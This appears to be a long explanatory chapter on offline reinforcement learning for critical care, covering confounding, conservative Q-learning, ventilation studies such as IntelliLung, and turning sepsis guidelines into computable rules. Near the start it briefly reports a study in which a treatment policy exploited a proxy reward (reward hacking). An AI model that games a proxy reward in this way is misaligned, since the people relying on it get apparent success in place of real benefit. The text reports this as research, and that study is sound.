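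In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) kept the cost-based reward and learned a correction from comparisons between pairs of simulated treatment courses. Their policy outperformed both the base policy and the alternative methods, but in glucose control, training for longer on the corrected reward eventually made the results worse again. They generated the comparisons from the simulator's true reward because collecting enough from experts would have cost too much.

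*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) applies a related idea to sepsis, learning the reward from written clinical accounts instead of setting it by hand. Zhao cautions that someone must still decide which outcomes matter, and how much, when a reward is learned from preferences or text.

The glucose experiments show that a policy can exploit a proxy that looked reasonable under ordinary treatment. They give no estimate of how often this would happen in a hospital, where nobody would reward low insulin spending alone.

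### When the sickest patients get the most treatment

In the glucose simulator, low insulin spending was correlated with good health because healthier patients needed less insulin. Hospital records contain the same pattern for most treatments, and it can mislead a learner even if the reward is correct. This problem is called confounding, in which a factor such as illness severity affects both the treatment and the outcome.

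Suppose the records hold 1,000 patients, half with mild and half with severe illness, and clinicians treat mostly the severe cases.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mild cases | 50 patients, 4% die | 450 patients, 5% die |
| 500 severe cases | 450 patients, 40% die | 50 patients, 50% die |
| All 1,000 patients | 500 patients, 36.4% die | 500 patients, 9.5% die |

Treatment lowers mortality both in patients who are severely ill and in those who are not. But 90% of the treated patients were severely ill and 90% of the untreated ones were not, so pooled mortality is higher with treatment (36.4%) than without it (9.5%). A learner that has no information about severity therefore learns to withhold treatment. Under the AI Clinician's reward, it would give treatment a Q-value of about 27 and no treatment a Q-value of 81.

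If a hospital followed this policy and treated nobody, 27.5% of its patients would die, not 9.5%. If it treated everybody, 22% would die. A million patients with the same pattern would produce the same two pooled percentages, so more data would increase the statistical confidence in the wrong answer.

Recording severity accurately solves the problem, because the learner can then compare treated and untreated patients within each severity group. A rough measure may not be enough. Suppose a blood test correctly classifies 95% of severe cases and 95% of mild cases, whether or not the patients are treated. Treatment still looks harmful in both of the groups the test identifies. Among patients labeled severe, 39.8% of the treated and 35.5% of the untreated die, because the few mild cases in this group mostly went untreated and survived. Among patients labeled mild, 15.6% of the treated and 5.3%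 of the untreated die.

The example is extreme, since clinicians rarely follow a single factor so closely, and intensive-care records contain many measures of severity. But *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* explains that no statistical test can verify that the records include every confounder. Clinicians have to judge whether something important is missing.

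Developers can also lose information that the hospital did record, for instance when they sort patients into groups or condense several hours into one time step. The same paper sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original fell to 14%. At most one of these groupings can have kept all the information that mattered for choosing treatment, and perhaps none did.

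### The policy of giving no drugs

A similar error has appeared in real sepsis data. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues reported that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of their results. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the evaluation method caused this, because it gives weight to patients whose recorded treatment matches the policy. For a no-drug policy, it keeps only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. In the example above, the same method would predict 9.5% mortality for a policy under which 27.5% of patients would die.

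Komorowski and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician's score does not have this problem. They write that a strong bias towards healthy, untreated patients would have led the system to recommend no treatment most of the time, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. That is a fair reply to the charge that the AI Clinician learned to withhold drugs, but it does not show that the score is right. Ji and colleagues point out that researchers have justified learned policies with the same evaluation methods that gave the no-drug policy a high value.

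Researchers wrote the no-drug policy themselves as a comparison, so its result shows that the estimate was wrong, not that a learner exploited the error. Confounding may also help explain why some learned policies undertreated the sickest patients, but small samples could produce the same pattern, and nobody has separated the two causes.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simple sepsis simulator built by Oberst and Sontag, who hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learner. Two standard evaluation methods gave the resulting policy optimistic scores, but it performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator. The review attributes the failure to both the hidden information and the limited data.

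Confounding can also make treatment look better than it is. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) used the same simulator with a hidden factor that affected whether patients received antibiotics at the start. Standard methods overestimated the value of a policy with antibiotics and underestimated the value of one without them. A developer therefore cannot correct for confounding by always favouring more treatment.

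Leaving other treatments out of the model can also lead to overtreatment. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* describes a policy trained to decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator. The policy recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The paper concludes that the policy had identified patients who needed more care and chose the only care available. Adding fluids and vasopressors to the options eliminated the excess.

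### Why staying close to the data does not remove confounding

Limits on how far a policy may depart from recorded treatment guard against estimates based on too few patients. In the example of 1,000 patients, clinicians treated 500 and left 500 untreated, so the records contain ample data on both choices. If a developer allows only a small departure, the policy might treat 40% of patients instead of 50%, still without regard to severity. Estimated mortality then falls from 23% to 20.3%, but actual mortality rises to 25.3%. The limited policy does less harm than treating nobody, but it is still worse than what the clinicians did.

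Even a policy that copies how often clinicians treat would do harm. If it treated half of all patients without data on who was severely ill, 24.75% would die, compared with 22.95% under the clinicians, or 18 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Fewer died under the clinicians because they directed treatment to those who needed it most, which the policy cannot do without that data.

Zhao makes the same point about conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the records. The method reduces extrapolation beyond the data but "cannot repair unidentified causal effects", which are effects that cannot be determined from the records, however many patients they include.

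Some evaluation methods try to allow for hidden factors. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* calculates a worst-case value for each policy, assuming that the hidden factor influences only one decision. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests another method on the sepsis simulator, with diabetes status missing for about a quarter of patients. Researchers can check the answer in a simulator because they know what they hid, but in intensive care a clinician may act at any decision on something that never enters the record, such as how the patient looks.

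## Keeping the policy close to recorded treatment

Staying close to recorded treatment protects against values estimated from few or no patients, but it cannot correct for hidden confounding. Developers can remove rarely given treatments from the options, lower their estimated values, or restrict the learning step to recorded treatments. Most of these methods have a setting for how far the policy may depart from clinicians' choices, and at the strictest setting the policy copies those choices.

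### Taking rare treatments off the list

The AI Clinician's minimum of five patients per treatment is a simple limit of this kind. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how learning can fail without such a limit. They trained two copies of an algorithm to make a simulated one-legged robot hop. One copy controlled the robot to collect data, and both learned from that data. The other copy did much worse in every trial. Even with records of an expert policy, the learner soon chose movements that the expert had not made, because it overestimated their value.

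Their solution, batch-constrained Q-learning, considers only actions that resemble those recorded in similar states ("batch" is an older word for a fixed set of records). They proved that in a deterministic problem, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, the learned policy does at least as well as the recorded one from any recorded state. The guarantee does not apply to medicine, because patients in the same state can respond differently to the same treatment.

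Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted the method to a fixed list of actions, such as the 25 sepsis treatments. A network trained to imitate the clinicians estimates G(a | s), the probability that a clinician would give treatment a in state s. A treatment stays on the list only if

G(a | s) / max G(a′ | s) > τ

where the maximum runs over all treatments a′ and the threshold τ lies between 0 and 1. The learner applies this rule when it calculates the target for earlier decisions as well as when it chooses a treatment, so the inflated value of an excluded treatment cannot spread backwards. With τ at 0, the method is ordinary Q-learning, and with τ at 1 it imitates the clinicians.

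In the patient state that Ji and colleagues examined, clinicians gave the common treatment 161 times and the aggressive one six times, a ratio of about 0.04. A threshold of 0.1 would exclude the aggressive treatment and any other given fewer than 17 times. But the ratio doesn't account for how many patients there were. If a state has only ten patients and clinicians gave each of five treatments twice, every treatment has a ratio of 1 and passes the threshold.

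The method outperformed the other algorithms tested on Atari video games, using ten million recorded steps from a partly trained player. It performed about as well as that player would with its random moves removed, and the paper compares the method to a robust form of imitation. In 2025, *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* still presented the method as the remedy for treatments absent from the records.

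### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning keeps every treatment on the list but lowers the estimates of those that clinicians seldom gave. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed several versions. The one that suits a fixed list of treatments chooses the Q-values that minimise this loss:

α · E[ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Σ β(a | s) Q(s, a) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ]

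Each E is an average over the records, and each sum is over all treatments a. β(a | s) is the share of patients in state s whom clinicians gave treatment a.

- The squared error is the ordinary Q-learning part. It pulls each recorded treatment's estimate towards y, the Q-learning target.
- The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum. Minimising it pushes down the highest estimates in each state, whether or not clinicians ever gave those treatments.
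- The subtracted sum is the average estimate for the treatments that clinicians chose. Because of the minus sign, minimising the loss pushes these estimates up.
- α sets the strength of the penalty. (It is unrelated to the learning rate α in Q-learning.)

We can return to Ji and colleagues' state and assume that clinicians gave only two treatments there. Of the 161 patients given the common treatment, 148 survived, and all six given the aggressive treatment survived. With a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, the estimated average rewards from the records are 0.84 for the common treatment and 1 for the aggressive one. The penalty changes these estimates as follows.

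| Strength of the penalty, α | Common treatment | Aggressive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.92 | −1.14 |

With a weak penalty, the aggressive treatment still ranks first. A strong penalty lowers its estimated value below −1, the value of certain death, and slightly overestimates the common treatment, so the individual values are not realistic forecasts. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy as a whole does not exceed its true value. The more records there are, the smaller α can be. The researchers also point out that training uses only recorded states, so a policy in use can still reach unfamiliar ones.

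*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2023) compared conservative Q-learning with double deep Q-learning on records of ventilated patients from MIMIC-III. One of the settings was tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, which is usually 4 to 8 millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight. Double deep Q-learning often recommended more than 15, which clinicians rarely use and earlier research links to lung injury. Conservative Q-learning mostly recommended between 5 and 7.5.

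The estimated value of the double deep Q-learning policy was also higher than 1, the highest possible return for any patient. The excess was larger for patients with unusual measurements. The estimate for conservative Q-learning stayed below 1 in both groups, as a correct estimate must, but this doesn't prove that it was correct.

### Implicit Q-learning and critic ensembles

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine proposed implicit Q-learning in 2021. It never uses the values of unrecorded treatments, because it replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with a separate estimate, V(s′), of how good the next state is. The learner fits V only to the Q-values of recorded treatments and penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. V therefore ends up between the average and the highest Q-value of the recorded treatments.

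In the two-treatment example, suppose errors on the low side have a weight of 0.8 and errors on the high side 0.2. The six lucky survivors then barely affect V, which is about 0.86, close to the average of 0.84. Ordinary Q-learning would instead pass a value of 1 back to earlier decisions.

The policy learns by weighted imitation, copying recorded treatments with more weight on those whose Q-value is higher than V. For the aggressive treatment to become the policy's most likely choice, each of its six records would need about 27 times the weight of a record of the common treatment.

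A critic ensemble is a group of networks that each estimate Q-values. In the version that An and colleagues proposed in 2021, the learner uses the lowest estimate, and an extra term in the loss encourages the networks to differ. The networks should agree where records are plentiful, but their estimates spread out where records are missing, and the lowest estimate then makes the learner less likely to choose the treatment. However, as in double deep Q-learning, the networks all learn from the same patients, so they can share an overestimate.

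### The IntelliLung ventilation study

IntelliLung is a European project to recommend ventilator settings. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) tested all three approaches on the same 12,572 adults, who had spent at least four hours on a ventilator in intensive care in American and European hospitals. Their records, from three public databases, cover 1,252,505 hours of ventilation. Every hour, the policy chooses six settings: the ventilation mode, the breathing rate, the tidal volume, the driving pressure that inflates the lungs, the pressure left in the lungs after each breath, and the share of oxygen in the air.

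For conservative Q-learning, clinicians divided each setting into ranges, which gave 26,880 possible combinations. Only 1,870, or 7%, occurred in the records, and the team removed the rest. They argue that the missing combinations include dangerous ones that clinicians avoid, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen. The records hold about 670 hours per remaining combination, but the average patient contributed about 100 hours. A combination that appeared only once still counts as observed.

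The team also estimated a value for each range of each setting and added the six values together. The network then has to learn only a few dozen values instead of 1,870, which makes better use of limited data. However, a sum cannot represent settings that do harm only in combination, like the small breaths with little oxygen.

#### A reward for time off the ventilator

Yousuf and colleagues avoided a reward based on death alone, because death also depends on the underlying disease. Their reward for each hour has three parts:

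- a score from 0 to 1 for the weighted share of seven measurements, such as blood pH and oxygen pressure, that are within a safe range
- a time penalty of −1
- a bonus proportional to the patient's ventilator-free days, counted up to a limit of 28 or 30 days after ventilation starts. The count stops if the patient dies or needs the ventilator again, and a patient who dies on the ventilator gets zero.

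The time penalty cancels the highest possible score for safe measurements, so these two terms give the policy no gain from keeping a stable patient on the ventilator. The bonus could bring that incentive back because it is awarded every hour. Yousuf and colleagues consider this problem solved because the bonus falls to zero as ventilation approaches the limit.

Whether the reward favours longer stays depends on the weight of the bonus. Suppose the limit is 30 days, the safe-range score is 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.99 per hour. With a weight of 1, three days on the ventilator score about 36 in total and five days about 44, so the longer stay scores higher. With a weight of 0.2, the totals are about −1 and −2, so the shorter stay scores higher. The clinicians' estimated total was negative, which suggests a small weight. The learned values also fell as stays grew longer (correlation −0.33)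 and rose with time in the safe ranges (0.37). With a reward for survival alone, the values had almost no correlation with time in the safe ranges.

The version published in March 2026, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, adds a procedure for balancing the parts of the reward.

#### The highest value lies furthest from the data

To measure how close each policy stayed to the records, the team trained a network on the recorded pairs of state and treatment, then used it to calculate how likely the policy's choices were. The scale is logarithmic, and a higher number means the policy is closer to the records.

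| Policy | Estimated value | Closeness to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | not calculated |
| Implicit Q-learning | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| Critic ensemble | −3.02 | −38.13 |

The further a policy lies from the data, the higher its estimated value. The more distant policies may have found better treatments, or their estimates may be more inflated. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation method can overestimate values when the shift is large. They expect clinicians to be most willing to adopt the implicit Q-learning policy, which has the lowest estimated value of the three and is by far the closest to recorded practice.

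They also show that a common check on closeness, comparing how often each setting was chosen overall, can mislead. The learned policies chose each tidal volume about as often as clinicians did, but when the team took the patient's state and the other settings into account, closeness for tidal volume was −11.77 for implicit Q-learning and −167.77 for the critic ensemble. A policy can use large and small breaths in the usual proportions and still give them to the wrong patients. Kondrup and colleagues' evidence for safe settings consists mostly of such overall distributions, so it shows that conservative Q-learning avoided extreme settings but not that each patient got a suitable one.

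### From a range back to an exact dose

A ventilator needs an exact setting, so if a policy recommends 40% to 60% oxygen, someone has to choose a single value from that range. That choice can again move the policy away from the recorded treatments.

Yousuf and colleagues measured this shift with their implicit Q-learning policy, which normally chooses exact settings. They sorted its choices into ranges and then converted the ranges back to exact settings in four ways.

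| How the team chose a number from the range | Closeness to the data |
|---|---|
| No conversion | −0.38 |
| The most common recorded value | −35.99 |
| A random value near the most common one | −262.21 |
| The average recorded value | −618.84 |
| Any value in the range, with equal probability | −2,452.91 |

Even the best conversion put the policy about as far from the data as the critic ensemble did. The conservative Q-learning figure in the earlier table includes the same kind of conversion, so part of its distance comes from the ranges rather than the learning method.

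Some of this shift may be harmless. Clinicians tend to choose round numbers, so the network would classify an oxygen share of 47.3% as very unusual, even though its effect on the patient would hardly differ from that of 45%. Wide ranges, such as the AI Clinician's highest fluid range, are more worrying because choosing a number within them amounts to a second treatment decision, which the policy's estimated value does not cover.

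In practice, a clinician would choose an exact value within the range based on the patient, which may work better than any fixed conversion. Yousuf and colleagues warn that showing a range could still bias clinicians towards a poor choice within it. They prefer to let the policy choose exact values, as their versions of implicit Q-learning and the critic ensemble do.

### Penalising distance directly

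Some recent methods subtract a penalty from the reward based on distance from the records. Wanjari's geometric pessimism, from 2026, adds such a penalty to implicit Q-learning. For each recorded pair of state and treatment, the method calculates the average distance to the ten most similar pairs. The 30% of pairs with the closest neighbours receive no penalty, and the penalty for the others grows with distance. Because the records never change, the computer can calculate all the penalties before training.

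Wanjari proved that a large enough penalty keeps the estimate below the true value, provided that neither changes too quickly between similar patients or doses. Medicine does not always meet that condition. A single finding, such as an allergy, can make an otherwise good drug dangerous for a patient whose other measurements are ordinary.

On sepsis data from MIMIC-III, the penalty reduced the policy's agreement with clinicians from 68.7% to 64.2% overall but raised it from 75.0% to 86.4% in the last few steps of each stay. Wanjari interprets the rise as a sign that the policy handles discharges and crises well, although the figure includes agreement with the treatment of patients who died. By the learner's own Q-values, the policy's choices were slightly better than the clinicians', while those of plain implicit Q-learning were slightly worse. Because these values come from the learner being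 tested, they are weak evidence of a benefit to patients.

Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, used a penalty based on density, meaning how many similar records there are. Their patients had cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, and depended on a small pump that moves blood from the heart into the aorta. As the heart recovers, clinicians lower the pump level step by step. The policy learns this weaning in a simulator built from the records of 379 patients, with the reward

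r(s, a) − λ [ c − log p(s, a) ]

Here p is the estimated density of records around state s and pump level a, c is a threshold, and λ sets the strength of the penalty or bonus. A pair with a density below c receives a penalty, and one above it receives a bonus. Because p covers the state as well as the treatment, the penalty also discourages the policy from leading patients into conditions that are rare in the records. A guardian that Yan and colleagues designed for sepsis in 2025 also discourages this.

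Tumay and colleagues argue that the density of recorded data is a better guide than a model's uncertainty. Because patients vary, predictions can be uncertain even where records are plentiful, and penalizing uncertainty then discourages well-tested treatment. In a test on artificial data, adding noise reduced the reward of an uncertainty-based method by 10.6% and that of a density-based method by less than 0.1%.

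On real patient data, their policy scored 0.687 for the patient's physical condition, compared with 0.557 for the clinicians' choices. A second score, with a maximum of 1, rewards turning down the pump while the patient is stable. On that score, their policy reached 0.173 and the clinicians 0.053. A policy that simply imitated clinicians reached 0.345, but it scored only 0.175 for physical condition.

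All of these scores come from six-hour courses in the simulator, not from patients. Premature weaning would leave an unstable patient on a low pump level. The records contain few such cases, so the simulator is least reliable where a mistake would matter most. One of the researchers works for Abiomed, which makes such pumps and helped fund the study.

### Familiar treatments can still be wrong

IntelliLung's list of 1,870 combinations is the same for every patient, so the policy can still choose a high ventilator pressure that suits someone with stiff lungs for someone whose blood pressure it would lower dangerously. Batch-constrained Q-learning is stricter because it considers what clinicians did in similar states, but it can judge similarity only from the recorded variables, which may omit important facts such as recent surgery.

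Staying close to the data also preserves clinicians' hazardous habits, because none of the methods above can distinguish a common mistake from common good practice. Yousuf and colleagues note that clinicians worldwide adhere poorly to guidelines for protecting the lungs, and the records in their study include tidal volumes of up to 12 millilitres per kilogram. They acknowledge that their policy may recommend an unsafe setting if clinicians used that setting, and they plan to add ventilation guidelines for this reason.

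A policy kept close to recorded treatment can imitate doctors even where they may have undertreated patients. Nambiar and colleagues used data from 1,302,461 clinic visits by 71,863 patients with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the past few months, of 7% or less, but they left treatment unchanged in 51.2% of visits where it was higher. Nambiar and colleagues suspect that some of these patients needed more treatment, although no change may be right for a frail patient.

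| Policy | Agrees with the doctor | Intensifies treatment when HbA1c is above 7% | Avoids starting sulphonylureas after age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | 98.1% |
| Conservative Q-learning, α = 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 98.7% |
| Conservative Q-learning, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 98.4% |
| Conservative Q-learning, rebalanced records | 41.3% | 76.1% | 93.1% |
| Double deep Q-learning | 1.5% | 97.5% | 93.1% |

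With the strong penalty, the policy intensified treatment slightly less often than the doctors did. A weaker penalty made it more active with hardly any loss in compliance with the age rule for sulphonylureas, a class of glucose-lowering drugs. Rebalancing the records so that every treatment appeared equally often in training made the policy more active still, but compliance fell to the level of double deep Q-learning. Rebalancing increased the share of the rarest treatment about 776-fold. Because it repeats records without adding new patients, it also gives more weight to chance outcomes among the few patients who received that treatment.

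### Why a developer might accept the cost

The case for strong conservatism is that old records give developers no reliable way to separate real improvements from errors. If IntelliLung's developers chose the policy with the highest estimated value, they would also be choosing the one with the least reliable estimate. A policy that stays near current practice may miss a better treatment, but patients still receive roughly the care they would have had anyway. One that departs from current practice because of an inflated estimate may cause harm that ordinary care would have avoided. Clinicians are also more likely to recognise the complications of a treatment they use every day.

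Even a policy that adds nothing new could help an inexperienced clinician by recommending what most colleagues do. In Kondrup and colleagues' study, a policy that imitated clinicians had an estimated value of 0.572, compared with 0.502 for the clinicians themselves, possibly because imitation averaged out individual clinicians' lapses. But the team calculated the two figures by different methods, so the difference may not be real.

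Imitating clinicians is also risky when the records omit what guided them, as in the example where copying their treatment rate caused 18 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Conservatism is also harder to justify where doctors already know that common practice is poor. However, a developer who lowers α to correct one bad habit loosens the limit on every other treatment too. It would be safer to relax the limit only for treatments that trials support, and to forbid common treatments that trials have shown to be harmful. The developer has to identify these treatments from guidelines, because they can't be identified by how often they appear in the records.

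## Turning a guideline into a rule a computer can check

Guideline panels write for clinicians, who can judge whether a recommendation fits the patient. A computer can only check conditions on recorded values, such as whether a tidal volume exceeds 396 millilitres. A developer therefore has to replace each judgement with a number or a recorded fact, and two developers can turn the same guideline sentence into different rules.

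The current international sepsis guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* by Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), replaced the 2021 edition in March 2026. It has 129 statements, 46 of them new, which the Society of Critical Care Medicine lists in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026).

The panel grades most of its advice. "We recommend" marks a strong recommendation, which applies to nearly every patient in the situation described. "We suggest" marks a conditional one, which most patients would want but a substantial proportion would not. About four in five of the graded recommendations are conditional. A strong recommendation can rest on weak evidence. For example, the panel strongly recommends giving antibiotics for septic shock immediately, ideally within an hour of recognising it, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. A program that stores only "one hour"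 loses both the strength of the recommendation and the certainty of the evidence.

### Limiting the size and pressure of each breath

Large breaths and high pressures can injure the lungs, especially in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation that stiffens them. For adults with sepsis and ARDS, the panel recommends a tidal volume of 6 millilitres per kilogram rather than more than 10. It also recommends a goal of at most 30 centimetres of water (cmH₂O) for the plateau pressure, the pressure in the lungs when air stops flowing at the end of a breath in. Both recommendations are strong and rest on high-certainty evidence, so they are among the easier ones to encode.

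Clinicians use predicted body weight here, because lungs do not grow when a person gains weight. For men it is 50 + 0.91 × (height in centimetres − 152.4) kilograms, and for women 45.5 replaces the 50. A man 170 centimetres tall has a predicted weight of 66 kilograms, so at 6 millilitres per kilogram his limit is 396 millilitres. If he weighs 100 kilograms and the program uses his actual weight, it will allow 600 millilitres, or about 9 per kilogram of predicted weight.

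A first version of the rule is:

If the patient has sepsis and ARDS, then tidal volume ÷ predicted weight ≤ 6 and plateau pressure ≤ 30.

The developer still has to settle several points:

- **Who has ARDS.** For patients with respiratory failure but no ARDS, the panel suggests 6 to 8 millilitres per kilogram. SCCM warns that clinicians often miss ARDS or diagnose it late, so a breath of 7.5 may comply with the recorded diagnosis and still be too large for the patient.
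- **Whether 7 is a violation.** The recommendation compares 6 with more than 10 and does not cover the values between them. A developer could defend a limit of 6, 8 or 10.
- **Whether exactly 30 is acceptable, and for how long a patient may exceed it.** Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual target as below 30.
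- **What to do when nobody measured the plateau pressure.** A clinician normally has to pause the ventilator at the end of a breath to measure it, so readings can be hours apart.

Peak pressure is an unreliable substitute for plateau pressure, although the ventilator displays it with every breath. During a breath of fixed volume, the peak also includes the pressure needed to push air through the airways. A patient with severe asthma might have a peak of 45 and a plateau of 22. A rule based on the peak would then call for smaller breaths, although the lungs are not overstretched.

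Dose ranges can also straddle a limit, as the AI Clinician's highest fluid range does. If the limit for a ventilation policy is 6 millilitres per kilogram and one of its options is 5 to 7.5, the developer must either forbid acceptable volumes such as 5.5 or allow excessive ones such as 7.5. Dividing the range at 6 solves the problem until a new edition of the guideline changes the limit.

### Giving 30 millilitres per kilogram in three hours

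For adults with septic shock, or whose tissues receive too little blood because of sepsis (hypoperfusion), the panel suggests "at least 30 mL/kg of IV crystalloid in the first 3 hr". A crystalloid is a salt solution given into a vein. The recommendation is conditional and its evidence is of low certainty. As a rule, it becomes:

If hypoperfusion or septic shock is present at time t₀, then crystalloid given from t₀ to t₀ + 3 hours ÷ weight ≥ 30.

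| Part of the rule | What the developer must decide |
|---|---|
| Hypoperfusion | Which signs count. The panel's examples are a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, a systolic pressure below 90, a systolic pressure markedly below the patient's usual level, and raised lactate. |
| t₀ | Whether the clock starts when the pressure falls, when a clinician recognises sepsis or when the patient arrives. |
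| Crystalloid given | Whether to count fluid from the ambulance or emergency department, which an intensive-care database may lack. |
| Weight | Whether to use actual, adjusted or ideal weight. |
| ≥ 30 | How much more is acceptable, since the recommendation has no upper limit. |
| Exceptions | Which "individual patient characteristics" justify a different volume. |

The choice of weight alone can change the volume of fluid by 0.8 litres. The panel advises using actual weight, or adjusted or ideal weight if the body mass index is above 30. A man who is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 110 kilograms has an index of 30.5. His ideal weight gives 2.5 litres and his adjusted weight, which lies between ideal and actual, gives 2.8. But Prescott and colleagues' table lists 3.3 litres for his height and weight, which is the figure for actual weight. Their footnote also defines adjusted weight in terms of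 itself, apparently by mistake, and a programmer who solved the equation as printed would get 2.7 litres. The programmer has to set a single threshold, whereas a clinician can start the fluid and reassess the patient as it runs in.

The AI Clinician's four-hour steps are too long to check this rule. Suppose a 70-kilogram patient received 2,100 millilitres in one step. The treatment complied if all of it ran in during the first three hours, but if it ran in evenly over the four hours, the patient had received only 1,575 millilitres by the deadline. The AI Clinician's data look the same in both cases. Shorter steps would help, but only if nurses recorded the times accurately.

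### Settings the policy controls and results it can only influence

An action constraint forbids or requires a treatment in a given state, so a computer can check it before anyone gives the treatment. A state constraint specifies the condition the patient should be kept in, such as a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg. The policy chooses the norepinephrine dose, but the resulting pressure also depends on the patient.

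Clinicians often miss state targets too, even in trials. Prescott and colleagues describe a trial in which clinicians were supposed to keep blood pressure at 60 to 65 mmHg in older patients with shock. The average in that group was 67, compared with 73 under usual care. An earlier trial compared targets of 65 to 70 and 80 to 85 mmHg, and the average exceeded the target range in both groups. A program that treated every reading outside the range as a failure would have flagged much of this care.

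The same limit can be either type of constraint, depending on the ventilator mode. In volume-controlled ventilation, the clinician sets the tidal volume, so the limit of 6 millilitres per kilogram is an action constraint. In pressure-controlled ventilation, the clinician sets a pressure, and the resulting volume depends on how easily the lungs stretch. Yu and colleagues' policy works this way. It sets the applied pressure, the pressure left after each breath, the breathing rate, the share of oxygen and the relative lengths of breathing in and out, but not the tidal volume.

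Suppose the man with a predicted weight of 66 kilograms receives 15 cmH₂O of pressure per breath. If his compliance, the volume his lungs take in for each cmH₂O, is 25 millilitres, his tidal volume is 375 millilitres, or 5.7 per kilogram. If he recovers and his compliance rises to 40, the same pressure delivers 600 millilitres, or 9.1 per kilogram. His tidal volume now exceeds the limit although nobody has changed a setting. A rule could lower the permitted pressure as compliance rises, but it would need a recent measurement of compliance.

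Separate limits can also miss the way these quantities combine. If the patient is not making any breathing effort, then approximately:

plateau pressure = pressure left after each breath + tidal volume ÷ compliance

Two patients can pass both rules even if a breath raises the pressure in one patient's lungs much more than in the other's. Suppose both receive 396 millilitres per breath, and both have a predicted weight of 66 kilograms and a pressure of 8 cmH₂O left in the lungs between breaths. In a patient with a compliance of 50, each breath raises the pressure by about 8 cmH₂O, to a plateau of about 16, while in a patient with a compliance of 20 it rises by about 20, to about 28. Yu and colleagues treat this rise, the driving pressure, as a key indicator of the risk of lung injury.

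*The "respiratory envelope", an aviation-inspired framework for patient tailored mechanical ventilation* (Meuwese, Oppersma and colleagues, 2026) criticises fixed, separate cut-offs for this reason. It proposes safety boundaries that depend on several variables at once and change with the patient's condition, like the limits within which an aircraft can fly safely. The framework is still a concept, so a developer cannot yet copy a rule from it.

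### Missing facts and conflicting recommendations

Some exceptions depend on what a clinician sees. The panel suggests giving fluid first and then a vasopressor if needed, but it allows clinicians to start both at once in unstable shock, which they should identify by physical examination. The signs include mottled skin and an ashen appearance, and the AI Clinician's inputs include neither. A rule that blocked vasopressors until the patient had received enough fluid could therefore delay treatment for the patients who need it most urgently.

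A rule can also fail because the recorded values are wrong. Habli and colleagues note that a clinician may ignore a wildly abnormal blood result that could come from a sampling error, whereas the same result would trigger a simple threshold rule. According to SCCM, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate in shock, in people with darker skin and at saturations below 90%. A rule meant to keep saturation above 90% therefore depends on a sensor that is less reliable once saturation falls below that level.

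Recommendations that make sense separately can also conflict in one patient. For moderate or severe ARDS, the panel suggests leaving a higher pressure in the lungs after each breath. Suppose a patient has 10 cmH₂O of this pressure and a driving pressure of 16, for a plateau pressure of 26. Raising the 10 to 15 would bring the plateau to 31, above the recommended limit, unless the extra pressure opened collapsed parts of the lungs and made them easier to stretch. Here the developer can give priority to the plateau limit because it is the stronger recommendation.

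Recommendation grades do not resolve every conflict. The panel suggests a mean arterial pressure of 60 to 65 mmHg for patients aged 65 or over with septic shock, but its fluid advice lists a pressure below 65 mmHg as a sign of hypoperfusion. If a 70-year-old on norepinephrine has a pressure of 62 mmHg, the pressure is on target under the first recommendation, but the second can call for at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. Both recommendations are conditional, so their grades do not determine which one to follow. A clinician can tell a dangerously low pressure on arrival from one deliberately kept low during treatment, but the developer has to write that distinction into the rule.

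The Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline suggests giving "at least" 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, which helped fund that guideline, suggests "up to" 30 in its own fluid guideline, so a program that enforced both would accept only a dose of exactly 30.

### What the 2026 edition changed

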